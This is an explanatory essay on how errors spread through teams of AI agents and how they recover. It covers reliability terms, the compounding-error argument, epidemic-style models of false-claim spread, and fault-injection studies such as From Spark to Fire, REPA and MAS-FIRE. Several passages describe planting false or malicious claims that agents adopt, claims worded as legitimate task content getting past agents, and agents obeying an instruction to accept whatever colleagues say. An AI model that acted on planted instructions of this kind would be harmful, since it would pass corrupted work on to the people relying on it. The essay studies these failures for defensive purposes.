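# How failures spread through systems of AI agents, and how recovery works or fails

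## What resilience means and how it differs from reliability

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. Older automation follows a set plan, whereas an agent adapts to what it observes. This lets it handle more variety but often makes it less reliable, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). A multi-agent system is a group of agents that pass messages, share data or depend on the same resources. Organisations have started to deploy such systems, in which, for example, an agent that processes new hires has to coordinate with one that sets up payroll.

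When one part of a system of AI agents fails in conditions nobody planned for, the failure may or may not spread, and the system may or may not recover. Fleets of driverless cars raise the same two questions. Telephone networks and ordinary software raised them long before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from those two fields.

A small software team with five agents and one shared code base illustrates the terms. The planner breaks a request into tasks and hands them out (engineers call this agent an orchestrator). The coder writes the code, the tester writes and runs tests, the reviewer approves or rejects each change, and the deployer puts approved code into service. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", and this team may do harm even if all five agents are good at their jobs.

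### From fault to failure

Computer engineers distinguish between fault, error and failure, which are near synonyms in everyday speech. They mostly follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is wrong behaviour that users or other components see. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

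Suppose an online shop asks the five agents to add gift cards. According to an old comment in the code base, the payment function takes amounts in dollars. Somebody switched the function to cents last spring and forgot to update the comment. The outdated comment is the fault, and it can lie dormant for months.

Then the coder reads it, and the coder's context, the text the model has available while it works, now contains a false claim. This false claim is the error. Nobody outside the coder could notice it yet, and it might still vanish harmlessly if the coder opened the payment function itself or the planner dropped the task. Instead, the coder fails by writing code that sends the number 20 for a twenty-dollar card and handing that code over.

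The coder's failure is an external fault for the tester. The tester reads the same comment and writes tests that expect 20, and the tests pass. The reviewer approves the code because the tests passed, and the deployer ships it. The system as a whole fails only when the shop sells twenty-dollar gift cards for twenty cents.

Avižienis and colleagues describe this chain in general terms, with a failure in one component becoming a fault in the next. A cascade is a sequence in which one component's failure causes or worsens the failure of others. Whether an error reaches the user depends partly on redundancy, which means having more than one component that can do or check the same job. The team had nominal redundancy, since either the tester or the reviewer could have stopped the bad code, but both relied on the comment that had misled the coder.

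### Three properties that come apart

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Robustness is the ability to keep working under foreseen kinds of disturbance. Resilience is the ability to limit, absorb and recover from disturbances, including ones nobody foresaw. People often confuse the three, and the easiest way to distinguish them is to look at systems that have one and lack another.

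Suppose the five agents finish 99 of every 100 requests in ordinary weeks but have no way to cope with a lost connection to the server that holds the code. If the connection drops for two minutes, every job under way fails. The team is reliable but not robust. The 99% figure is still correct, because it was stated on the condition that the network works.

A coder that gets one request in ten wrong is unreliable, but its team is still fairly resilient if the tester catches most of the damage, the deployer can restore yesterday's version within a minute, and a human engineer is on call for more unusual failures. Customers may hardly notice the difference between this team and one with a more reliable coder.

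Robustness without resilience is harder to spot because robust systems do well in tests. Suppose the team has automatic retries, a second code server and a written procedure for outages. If the server stays up but returns last week's copy of the code, every request succeeds and no alarm goes off. The agents spend the day building on stale files, and nobody knows how to untangle the result. The two properties can even conflict. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives an example from power lines, where composite poles are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make it harder to rebound.

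David Woods helped found the field of resilience engineering after a run of NASA accidents. By the 2010s, "resilience" had become a popular word with several meanings, which *Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts into four. Some people mean rebound, a return to normal after a shock, as when the deployer restores the old version and the shop charges the right price again. Others mean robustness. Woods prefers a third sense, which he calls graceful extensibility, the capacity to stretch when a surprise pushes the system past its limits. If urgent requests triple overnight, a team with this capacity postpones cosmetic work, moves the reviewer to testing and calls in a person before the queue grows unmanageable. The fourth sense describes networks built to keep adapting to new surprises over the long run as conditions change.

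The opposite of graceful extensibility is brittleness, which Woods (2016) describes in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* as a rapid collapse of performance once events push a system beyond its boundaries. He thinks systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge of them realise. In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), he argues that tuning a system for efficiency makes it more brittle. As scale and interdependence grow, he says, average performance improves but a larger share of the failures are big ones. A team whose usual measures improve every month could therefore be getting more brittle.

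Not everyone defines resilience as Woods does. The book chapter *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* counts a system as resilient if it can adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance, so that it keeps performing as required. By this definition, a test that crashes an agent and times its return is incomplete, because it measures rebound but not whether the team could have anticipated the crash and slowed down beforehand.

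A more awkward problem with applying Woods's ideas to AI is that his evidence comes from people, such as shuttle mission controllers, hospital emergency staff, and the engineers who keep large websites running. He calls the ability to catch breakdowns outside the plan "a fundamentally human capability" and holds that no unit has enough of it alone. In a mass-casualty event, an emergency room can adapt only up to a point before it needs help from the rest of the hospital, which has to notice that need. Five agents that each stick to their own role have no obvious equivalent to the rest of the hospital. Perhaps a planner could learn to play that part, but studies of nurses and flight controllers can't establish whether it could.

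"Unexpected" here means outside the conditions that the designers listed, which is different from "rare". In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods mentions that Houston had a "one-in-500-year" flood three years running. The frequency estimates were badly off, but everyone had listed floods as a possibility. He distinguishes this from what he calls model surprise, where the world no longer matches the assumptions behind the system's design. For the five agents, a disk that dies once in ten years is rare but expected. An out-of-date comment that misleads three agents in the same way could turn up every week and still be unexpected, if no designer ever thought of it. A reliability figure doesn't account for the comment, because it holds only under the stated conditions.

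### The compounding argument

According to a well-known argument, agents should be very bad at long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing a 100-step job is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In general, with a success rate of r per step and n steps, the chance is rⁿ.

The arithmetic is fine. It rests on premises that people often leave unsaid:

- The job succeeds only if every single step succeeds.
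- Steps fail independently, each with the same probability, whatever happened earlier and however long the job is.
- Nobody repairs a failed step.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) makes the argument most carefully. It uses data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Ord found that assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a human fitted the results about as well as METR's more complicated curve. Each agent would then have a half-life. If it had a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, it would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Under this assumption, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99%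 of the time is about a seventieth of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than the best model in Ord's data, which succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 59 minutes. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the same measure at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because there are so few long tasks to test on. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite that January would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). By November, METR had added tasks far longer than the original ones.

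Suppose each step would take a human one minute. An agent that succeeded at 99% of steps and never fixed its mistakes would then finish a 12-hour task about seven times in 10,000 attempts. Opus 4.6 finished tasks of that length about half the time. So either its steps succeed about 99.9% of the time, or it makes mistakes and fixes them, or the steps don't all have to succeed. We can't tell which from the completion rate alone.

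*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) provides some direct evidence of repair. Kwa and colleagues read several dozen transcripts of failed runs and saw that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes, while an older version of GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had just failed. The sample is small, and they judged the transcripts by eye. They also saw agents struggle without clear feedback, where one would expect repair to break down.

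For a while, the shape of the success curve looked like further evidence. In February 2026, Ord withdrew his constant-rate model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, with a shape parameter that equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and falls below 1 if the rate declines during a task. The parameter was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. These values may not mean that agents get better as they work, or that people improve even more.

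Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that we can't infer from these curves whether agents recover. If every task has its own constant failure rate, high for hard tasks and low for easy ones, nearly all the successes among the longest tasks will come from easy ones. The average failure rate will then seem to fall with length, even though it is constant within each task. Zhao simulated this situation and got a fitted shape of 0.53, a little below what Hamilton found for real agents. Ord himself had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

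Zhao also tested whether a step's success rate, r, stays the same in longer jobs. The task was a chain of small sums in which each answer feeds into the next, and the same 24 steps were either the whole task or the first half of a 48-step one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half. A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a wider gap at 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second. These are weak models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to the agents that companies use now, but r did fall in longer jobs for both models.

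A model's repeated attempts at the same task also don't seem to be independent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's count of METR's repeated runs, in which a model's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. If the attempts were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time. Much of the outcome depends on the particular task, so running the agent again may just produce the same failure.

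### What repair changes

Of the three premises, the assumption that errors are never repaired distorts the answer most. If the team's checks catch and fix 90% of the coder's errors before any other work builds on them, the success rate per step rises from 0.99 to 0.999, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. If r is the original success rate per step and c is the share of errors caught and fixed, the new success rate per step is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − c).

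| Errors caught and fixed | Success per step | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Half | 0.995 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.999 | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.9999 | 99% | 90% |

The coder is equally error-prone in every row. Repair delays the compounding of errors but doesn't stop it. The right-hand column shows that with 90% repair, a job ten times as long is back at 37%.

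The 90% figure also assumes that fixes introduce no new errors, that the checkers' blind spots differ from the coder's, which they did not in the gift-card case, and that somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. An agent can use a failed test to correct its code, but much other work provides no such feedback, and the results there are worse. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. I expect the compounding argument to mostly hold for tasks like that.

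For a service that runs all the time, the usual measure is availability, the share of time in which it works correctly:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)

Both times are averages, and the time between failures includes only the time when the system is running correctly. A shop that runs for 99 hours and then needs an hour to repair has an availability of 99%. Doubling the time between failures to 198 hours raises availability to about 99.5%, and so does halving the repair time to 30 minutes, because availability depends only on the ratio of the two times. Teams may find it much easier to restore a working version of an agent twice as fast than to make the agent fail half as often.

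Repair time has to be measured from when the failure starts, even if no one notices it until later. If the shop undercharges for three days and the deployer then restores the old code in one minute, the outage lasted three days and one minute. Availability also leaves out lasting harm, such as the loss on cards already sold at twenty cents.

### How trouble reaches many components

These calculations all treat the system as a single sequence of steps or a single service. In a multi-agent system, a problem can spread to many components in three ways.

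Passed-on content is the route of the gift-card error: one agent's wrong output becomes another agent's input, and the receiving agent builds on it.

Overload spreads when one component slows down or stops and its work piles up on the components still running, along with repeated requests. This sometimes continues long after the original problem has ended.

A shared cause makes several components fail together without any of them causing another to fail. For example, they may all run on the same model or read the same out-of-date comment.

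## How a false claim spreads from one agent to the others

While the gift-card bug spread from agent to agent, every agent kept working and every message arrived.

A crash is easier to handle than a false claim, because a missing reply is a sign of trouble. The planner can wait, ask again or give the task to another agent. A false claim arrives on time and in the expected format, so the receiving agent has no particular reason to check it. That agent may then restate the claim in its own words or turn it into something else, as the tester did when it wrote tests that expect 20. The reviewer then sees only that the tests pass and has no claim about dollars or cents to check.

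A Byzantine fault occurs when a component keeps running but sends wrong messages. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of agents built on language models withstood these faults better than groups of traditional agents, across various network layouts. A more recent test shows that the size of this advantage depends heavily on the model.

### Silence against a wrong answer

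*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of trouble directly. In each of 1,000 tasks, a main agent had to decide whether any of three candidates met a set of conditions and then calculate a number, using evidence that only its colleagues held. In one version, a colleague overlooked the first request. In another, the colleague's first reply was plausible but about the wrong thing, such as a failed clearance from April when the question was about March. Either way, the main agent could get the right evidence by asking again.

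| Main agent | All replies correct | One reply missing at first | One reply wrong at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 95.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 99.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 97.4% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 89.3% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.4% | 87.5% | 11.6% |

The wrong reply harmed all thirteen tested models more than silence did. Silence had little effect on most of them, but it cut Muse-Glimmer-30B's score from 99.1% to 51.9%.

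Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026, performed about equally well when every other agent was reliable, but were 45 points apart when one was wrong. Much of the gap came from how often they followed up on the wrong reply. Claude Opus 5 sent a corrective follow-up in 90.8% of the runs with a wrong reply, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.6%. Huang and colleagues then gave six models increasingly specific hints, up to telling them what to ask. Four came close to their normal accuracy. The other two stayed far below it even when told what to ask, so noticing the problem was not their only difficulty.

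These drops are probably larger than a typical mistake would cause, because the test's designers made sure every wrong reply would change the answer. But an agent could spot the wrong month by rereading its own question, whereas nothing about the gift-card comment looked wrong.

### Adoption and false consensus

So far the claim has only reached one reader. To follow it through a whole team, one needs a rule for when an agent counts as having taken it up. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, provide one. They track a single false claim, which may contradict the facts or may lack support in the evidence that the agent received. An agent adopts the claim in either of two ways:

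- Its output states the claim or logically implies it.
- Its output silently relies on the claim, so that the conclusion or action would no longer hold if someone removed or reversed the claim.

An agent that repeats the claim in order to reject it has not adopted it. The tester in the gift-card team adopted the claim without stating it. It never wrote that the payment function takes dollars, but its tests make sense only if the function does. A search of the team's messages for the false claim would miss this.

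In the same paper, agents reach false consensus when the share of them that have adopted the claim rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. Requiring it to stay there excludes a mistake that several agents make briefly and then correct. The agents don't have to discuss the claim or vote on it, and the gift-card team reached false consensus without any agent raising the subject.

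*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two different cases of this among agents that estimated probabilities. In a pipeline, the later stages committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence. In a group whose members criticised each other's estimates, a correct minority view disappeared under the criticism. The second case is arguably more worrying because the group already had the right answer.

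### A model borrowed from epidemics

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists model the spread of an infection. The transmission probability β is the chance that one agent's output leads a given reader to adopt the claim in the next round. The drop-out rate δ is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim abandons it by the next round, whether it forgets the claim, corrects itself or is corrected by an outside check. The message graph A records which agents read which other agents' output.

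Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. Each agent j that i reads has adopted it with probability sⱼ(t), so j converts i with probability β·sⱼ(t) and fails to do so with probability 1 − β·sⱼ(t). If these attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of the separate chances of failure. One minus that product is the chance that at least one succeeds. This gives the update rule:

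sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β·sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers an agent that already had the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that didn't have the claim and adopts it.

The rule becomes simpler while the claim is still rare. Almost every agent is then free to adopt it, so 1 − sᵢ is close to 1. Two agents will rarely convert the same reader at once, so the bracket is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ. What remains is approximately

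s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]·s(t)

where s is the list of all the agents' probabilities and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. If this step repeats many times, the claim's reach grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + β·ρ(A) per round, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the message graph. The factor is above 1 exactly when

β·ρ(A) > δ

The spectral radius of a matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If every agent forwards every message it receives to all of its readers, the spectral radius is the average factor by which the number of copies in circulation multiplies per round, over many rounds. If five agents all read each other, each copy becomes four every round, so the radius is 4. If a hub exchanges messages with four workers who don't talk to each other, one copy at the hub becomes four, and each worker sends one copy back to the hub. The number of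 copies multiplies by four every two rounds, so the radius is 2. In a one-way chain, the copies stop at the last agent, so the radius is 0.

For five fully connected agents, the best-fitting values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. This makes β·ρ(A) 1.48, about 59 times δ, so the condition is easily met. Suppose one agent has adopted the claim. A round later, it still holds the claim with probability 0.975, and each of the other four has adopted it with probability 0.37. The expected number of adopters is therefore 0.975 + 4 × 0.37, or about 2.5. Growth then slows because fewer agents are left to convert. The full rule gives about 3.9 adopters after the second round, 4.6 after the third and 4.8 after the fourth. To prevent early growth in this team, β would have to fall below 0.025 ÷ 4, or one successful transmission in 160.

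The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from 20 trials per layout, each with five agents and five rounds. The "claim" was a random, meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained it exactly. So β here measures how readily agents copy a string, which may have little to do with how readily they believe something. The researchers also adjusted two numbers to match an average curve with only four points.

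When Xie and colleagues fitted the same rule to runs in which a meaningful false instruction spread, its predictions were typically off by around 17 percentage points, compared with 4 for the codeword among fully connected agents. β was 0.37 when the agents were fully connected but 0.92 when they were in a chain. It therefore depends on the layout as well as the agents, so a developer couldn't measure it in one layout and reuse it in another.

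### Where the growth condition misleads

The chain is also a problem for the growth condition.

| Layout of five agents | Spectral radius | β | δ | Condition met? | Final share with the codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | Yes | 98% |
| Hub and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | Yes | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | No | 92% |

With a radius of 0, the condition fails for a chain whatever β is, and yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

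The condition describes what happens if a team exchanges messages indefinitely. In a one-way chain, no agent can hand the claim back to the first one. Once the first agent drops it, the second has no source left, and the claim eventually dies out along the whole chain. But with δ at 0.005, it takes about 138 rounds for the first agent to have a 50% chance of having dropped the claim, and the experiment lasted only five. Over such a short time, the result depends almost entirely on whether the four handovers succeed. The codeword passes straight down the chain with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72%, and an agent that misses it gets another chance in the next round, so a final share of 92% is to be expected.

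A false claim may also spread little in a team that meets the condition. When Xie and colleagues filtered the messages between four fully connected agents, β fell to 0.05 and δ was close to zero, so the condition still held. At that rate, the share of agents with the claim doubles only about every five rounds. Under the strictest filter, that share ended at 8%.

The condition predicts whether the loops in a team can sustain and amplify a claim without a fresh source. This is useful for agents that run for weeks and keep rereading each other's notes. For a job with a known number of steps, running the update rule forward for that many steps makes more sense. The gift-card team worked as a chain with a spectral radius of 0, yet the shop lost money on the first pass. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

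### An outdated notice in six frameworks

The more realistic experiments in *From Spark to Fire* concern accidental errors. Spontaneous mistakes vary too much to compare, so Xie and colleagues planted the same one every time, a plausible but outdated notice about data moving to a new source. They tested teams of three or four agents built with six open-source frameworks. In each team, they gave the notice to the agent that starts the work, then counted how many agents repeated or relied on it.

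In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the notice in every run. In LangChain, adoption averaged 89% and varied widely between runs. Several teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance role, but these roles did not reliably stop the notice.

The layout mainly affected how fast the notice spread. In LangChain and MetaGPT, which arrange agents in a chain, it reached one agent at a time. In LangGraph, where a supervisor directs the workers, most agents had it by the second step. In AutoGen and CAMEL, where all agents read a shared conversation, it had spread through the team by the third step.

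Where the notice started mattered much more. In LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks with a central agent, Xie and colleagues planted the notice with either that agent or a worker. It reached 100% in both frameworks when it started with the central agent, but only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started with a worker. If these figures are shares of agents, even the worker given the notice can't have stated it in many runs, because one agent out of four is already 25%. One possible reason is that a LangGraph worker acts only when the supervisor calls on it.

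The epidemic model doesn't account for a gap this large. During early growth, it gives the hub of a four-agent team about 1.7 times the weight of a worker, whereas the measured ratios were 6 and 10. The model treats every connection as equally likely to carry the claim, so it leaves out the filtering that occurs when a supervisor summarises, ignores or never requests a worker's output.

Xie and colleagues also argue that correction takes more effort as time passes, because later work builds on earlier work. This is plausible. If somebody had caught the gift-card error while the coder was reading the comment, the fix would have been one line. After release, it involved the code, the tests and the cards already sold. The paper's measurements add little to the argument, though. On average, 1.0 rounds of polluted work had accumulated when a correction came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at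 step 6. Waiting longer produces more polluted rounds almost by definition, and counting them doesn't show whether late corrections fail more often, which would be the more important result.

### Contagion or obedience

The 100% figures are open to a serious objection. Xie and colleagues planted the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, which an operator gives a model before it starts work and which developers train models to follow. An agent that repeats something from these instructions may be obeying them, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would treat a dubious remark from another agent.

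Obedience can't explain everything, because the other agents never saw those instructions and saw the notice only in their colleagues' output. But in a team with a hub, the hub's output is largely instructions to the workers, so obedience may also help explain how the claim spreads from the hub to them.

A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that the objection is largely right. When the false claim arrived as an ordinary, plainly worded message, it reached the final result in almost none of the runs in nearly every setting. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step calculation problems, at 46.7%. The comparison is imperfect because this experiment used malicious claims and checked the final result instead of counting agents. The low figures also depended on the wording. In most frameworks, claims that read like a legitimate part of the task got through in the great majority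 of runs.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises MAS-FIRE, a February 2026 study that deliberately introduced faults into agent teams. In one condition, the researchers told an agent to accept whatever another agent said. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, while the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the difference to GPT-5 being better at following instructions, including bad ones.

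How far an accidental error spreads therefore depends heavily on its source. A stale notice in the project's instructions or an old comment in the official code base has the same kind of authority as the planted notice, so it seems reasonable to expect it to spread to nearly all the agents. The 100% figures are probably far too high for a stray mistake in one worker's output.

Some researchers have found that errors shrink as they pass along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on general-knowledge topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the third, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789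 to 0.769.

The published averages weaken the main result. GPT-5.3's average score is identical, to six decimal places, to the average for the first position in the chain, and Llama 3's is identical to the average for the third, so evidently GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 always went last. The score may have fallen along the chain because the later agents corrected the earlier ones, or simply because Jamshidi and colleagues put the lowest-scoring model last. They would have to vary the order to separate the two explanations.

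A claim's topic may also matter. An agent can check a statement about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but its training wouldn't have covered whether a particular shop's payment function takes dollars or cents. False claims about such details will therefore probably survive more handovers.

### Predicting spread from the behaviour of single agents

The epidemic model gives every agent the same β. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead measure how each agent responds to bad input and combine the results. They call this method Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

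REPA starts with paired runs, in which a team of agents answers a question once normally and once with an inserted error, keeping everything else the same. A separate language model then compares the two runs at every agent and scores, from 0 to 1, how much the agent's input and output each changed. It scores four kinds of error, including factual errors and invented content. REPA predicts how far the inserted error changes the outcome, so the normal run doesn't have to be correct.

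From many such pairs, Yu and colleagues estimate two things for each agent. One is how strongly a change in its colleagues' outputs alters its own input. The other is how strongly a change in its input alters its output. With invented numbers and only one kind of error, the calculation for the coder and the tester might go like this:

1. An inserted error changes the coder's input by 0.6.
2. The coder's output usually changes half as much as its input, so it changes by 0.3.
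3. The tester also reads the original request, which dilutes the effect, and its input changes by 0.2.
4. The tester passes on 90% of any change, so its output changes by 0.18.

If the error can reach the final answer by several routes, REPA adds up their contributions. In matrix form, the predicted change in the final answer is

ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ)MB·z

Here z is the size of the inserted error, B determines which agents' inputs the error enters, M contains each agent's own response, and C picks out the final answer. W covers one handover, including the next agent's response to what it receives, so W² covers routes with two handovers, and so on. The sum ends at L, the number of handovers on the longest route. It works for a one-way chain because it adds up a limited number of actual routes instead of measuring growth over endless rounds.

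Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six team layouts and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with questions that require facts from several documents. The predictions used only the inserted error and the order in which the agents worked. The researchers ranked the conditions by how strongly the final answer reacted, then compared the predicted ranking with the measured one. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, REPA averaged 0.84. Direct regression, which fits one formula from the inserted error to the final answer and ignores the agents in between, averaged 0.47. A team's reaction seems to depend on its individual members in a way that researchers can measure in advance.

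REPA is much better at ranking than at predicting the size of a change. Its average error for size was between 0.22 and 0.24, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for direct regression. On questions about photosynthesis, it ranked the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its average error for the size of the effect was 0.39.

The scoring is another weak point because the scoring model received notes identifying the inserted error, along with an instruction to ignore them. Yu and colleagues later audited a stricter scoring method, but they acknowledge that the audit doesn't validate the earlier scores these predictions rely on.

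In their experiments, the teams' accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when false information entered at one agent. It fell by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared input received the same false information, but in that case the agents got the error from a common source rather than from each other. The smaller drop suggests that a single false claim doesn't usually take over a whole team, which is consistent with the low rates that Xie and colleagues found for plainly worded messages.

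REPA also helped with repair. Yu and colleagues disabled one or two agents in a team, so that they returned only a placeholder, and then allowed one repair, which restored a single agent's original instructions. REPA chose which agent to restore by looking for a decline that wasn't explained by declines in the agents upstream. This repair raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, close to the undamaged team's 0.32. The other policies did less well. One of them repaired the agent whose output had changed most, but that agent may only be reacting to another agent's fault.

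REPA achieved this good result under favourable conditions, because it had a record of the healthy team working on the same question, which operators of a real system would often lack. Returning a placeholder is also more like crashing than making a false claim, so the test doesn't show that one well-chosen repair would undo a false consensus.

In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues gave one agent, chosen with REPA, extra documents retrieved by a search. These teams were on average 19 percentage points more accurate than teams without retrieval and used 16% more tokens (the units of text by which providers usually bill). They used 55% to 60% as many tokens as teams in which every agent received the documents. Compared with those teams, they were 2 points less accurate on one model, 4 points more accurate on another, and more than 2 points less accurate on the third. All of these runs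 had clean inputs, so the 19-point gain is an improvement to a working team. It remains untested whether retrieval at the same agent would stop a false claim.

### What newer models have changed

Before these controlled experiments, researchers learned about failing agent teams mostly by reading their logs. In the best-known study of this kind, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures from more than 1,600 logged runs of seven frameworks into the 14 types of their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). According to Meiklejohn's summary, the frameworks failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. About 44% of the recorded failures were system design problems, 32% were breakdowns between agents and 24% were problems with checking the result.

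The most frequent type of failure was an agent repeating a step it had already completed, at 15.7%. None of the 14 types covers an agent adopting another agent's false claim. The closest are missing or incomplete checks, at 8.2%, and checks that approve wrong work, at 9.1%. A log shows that a check failed, but it usually can't show how the team would have done without the false claim. The paired runs in REPA are designed to show that.

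Such counts also depend on who reads the logs. *MASIF* (2026) used a recent Google model to look for hidden failures in 1,828 runs, over a thousand of them from MAST's collection. Two people checked 45 of the runs and found 21 failures the model had missed, but only five of those were found by both people.

Some of MAST's categories depend on the design of the teams it studied, whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), when each agent keeps its own private context, repeated steps (MAST's most common failure type), lost conversation history and restarted conversations no longer arise as failures of a shared process.

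Bad checking has lasted longer. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to agents built on newer models and found that mistaken approval separated failed from successful runs better than any other type of failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the figures were 83% and 43%. Part of this link is to be expected, since a run that ends with a wrong answer has usually passed some check along the way. But many of Kimi K2's successful runs also included a mistaken approval, so the mistake doesn't always make a run fail.

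Cemri and colleagues predicted that better models would not be enough to prevent failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their view that even organisations of sophisticated individuals can fail badly if the structure is flawed. The tests by Huang and colleagues support this prediction only in part. Claude Opus 5 lost only 6 points to a wrong reply, with no change to the team's structure, so a better model can remove most of this weakness. But GPT-5.6 Sol lost 53 points, which shows that strong general ability doesn't guarantee resistance to wrong replies.

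The problem returned when Huang et al. made the conditions harder, with tasks in which one colleague answered about the wrong thing, a second left out a necessary figure and a third missed the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the six models with reported results, getting 45.2% of these tasks right. GPT-5.6 Sol got 19.6% right.

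## Redundancy and failures with a shared cause

One defence against an agent's mistakes is to have other agents check its work. This redundancy works well if the checkers make different mistakes from the agent they check. It does little against a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together for the same reason.

In a cascade, one component passes something to the next, such as a message or a pile of unfinished work, while in a common-cause failure nothing passes between them. The gift-card bug involved both. The coder and the tester each read the outdated comment, so they would have made the same mistake even if they had never exchanged a message. The cascade came when the reviewer approved the code because the tests passed. A filter on the agents' messages might have protected the reviewer, but it couldn't have helped the tester.

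A failure with a shared cause can do far more damage than a failure that starts in one agent. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, false information lowered a team's accuracy several times as much when it reached every agent that read the shared input as when it entered at a single agent.

### The argument for more agents

Suppose three agents review every change to the code, each misses 10% of bugs, and any one of them can block a change. A bug gets through only if all three miss it, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With n reviewers who each miss a share p of bugs, the probability is pⁿ. The compounding argument used the same multiplication to show that long jobs should fail, but here it means that adding reviewers makes a missed bug less likely.

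The argument assumes that every bug is equally hard to spot, that reviewers miss bugs independently of one another, and that the team combines their verdicts soundly.

Some bugs are harder to find than others, and this alone makes extra reviewers much less effective. Suppose 90% of bugs are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each reviewer misses 55%. Each reviewer still misses 10% of bugs overall. But all three miss about 1.7% of bugs, 17 times the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent, and nearly all of those are hard. This happens because the reviewers find the same bugs difficult, even though they have no flaw in common.

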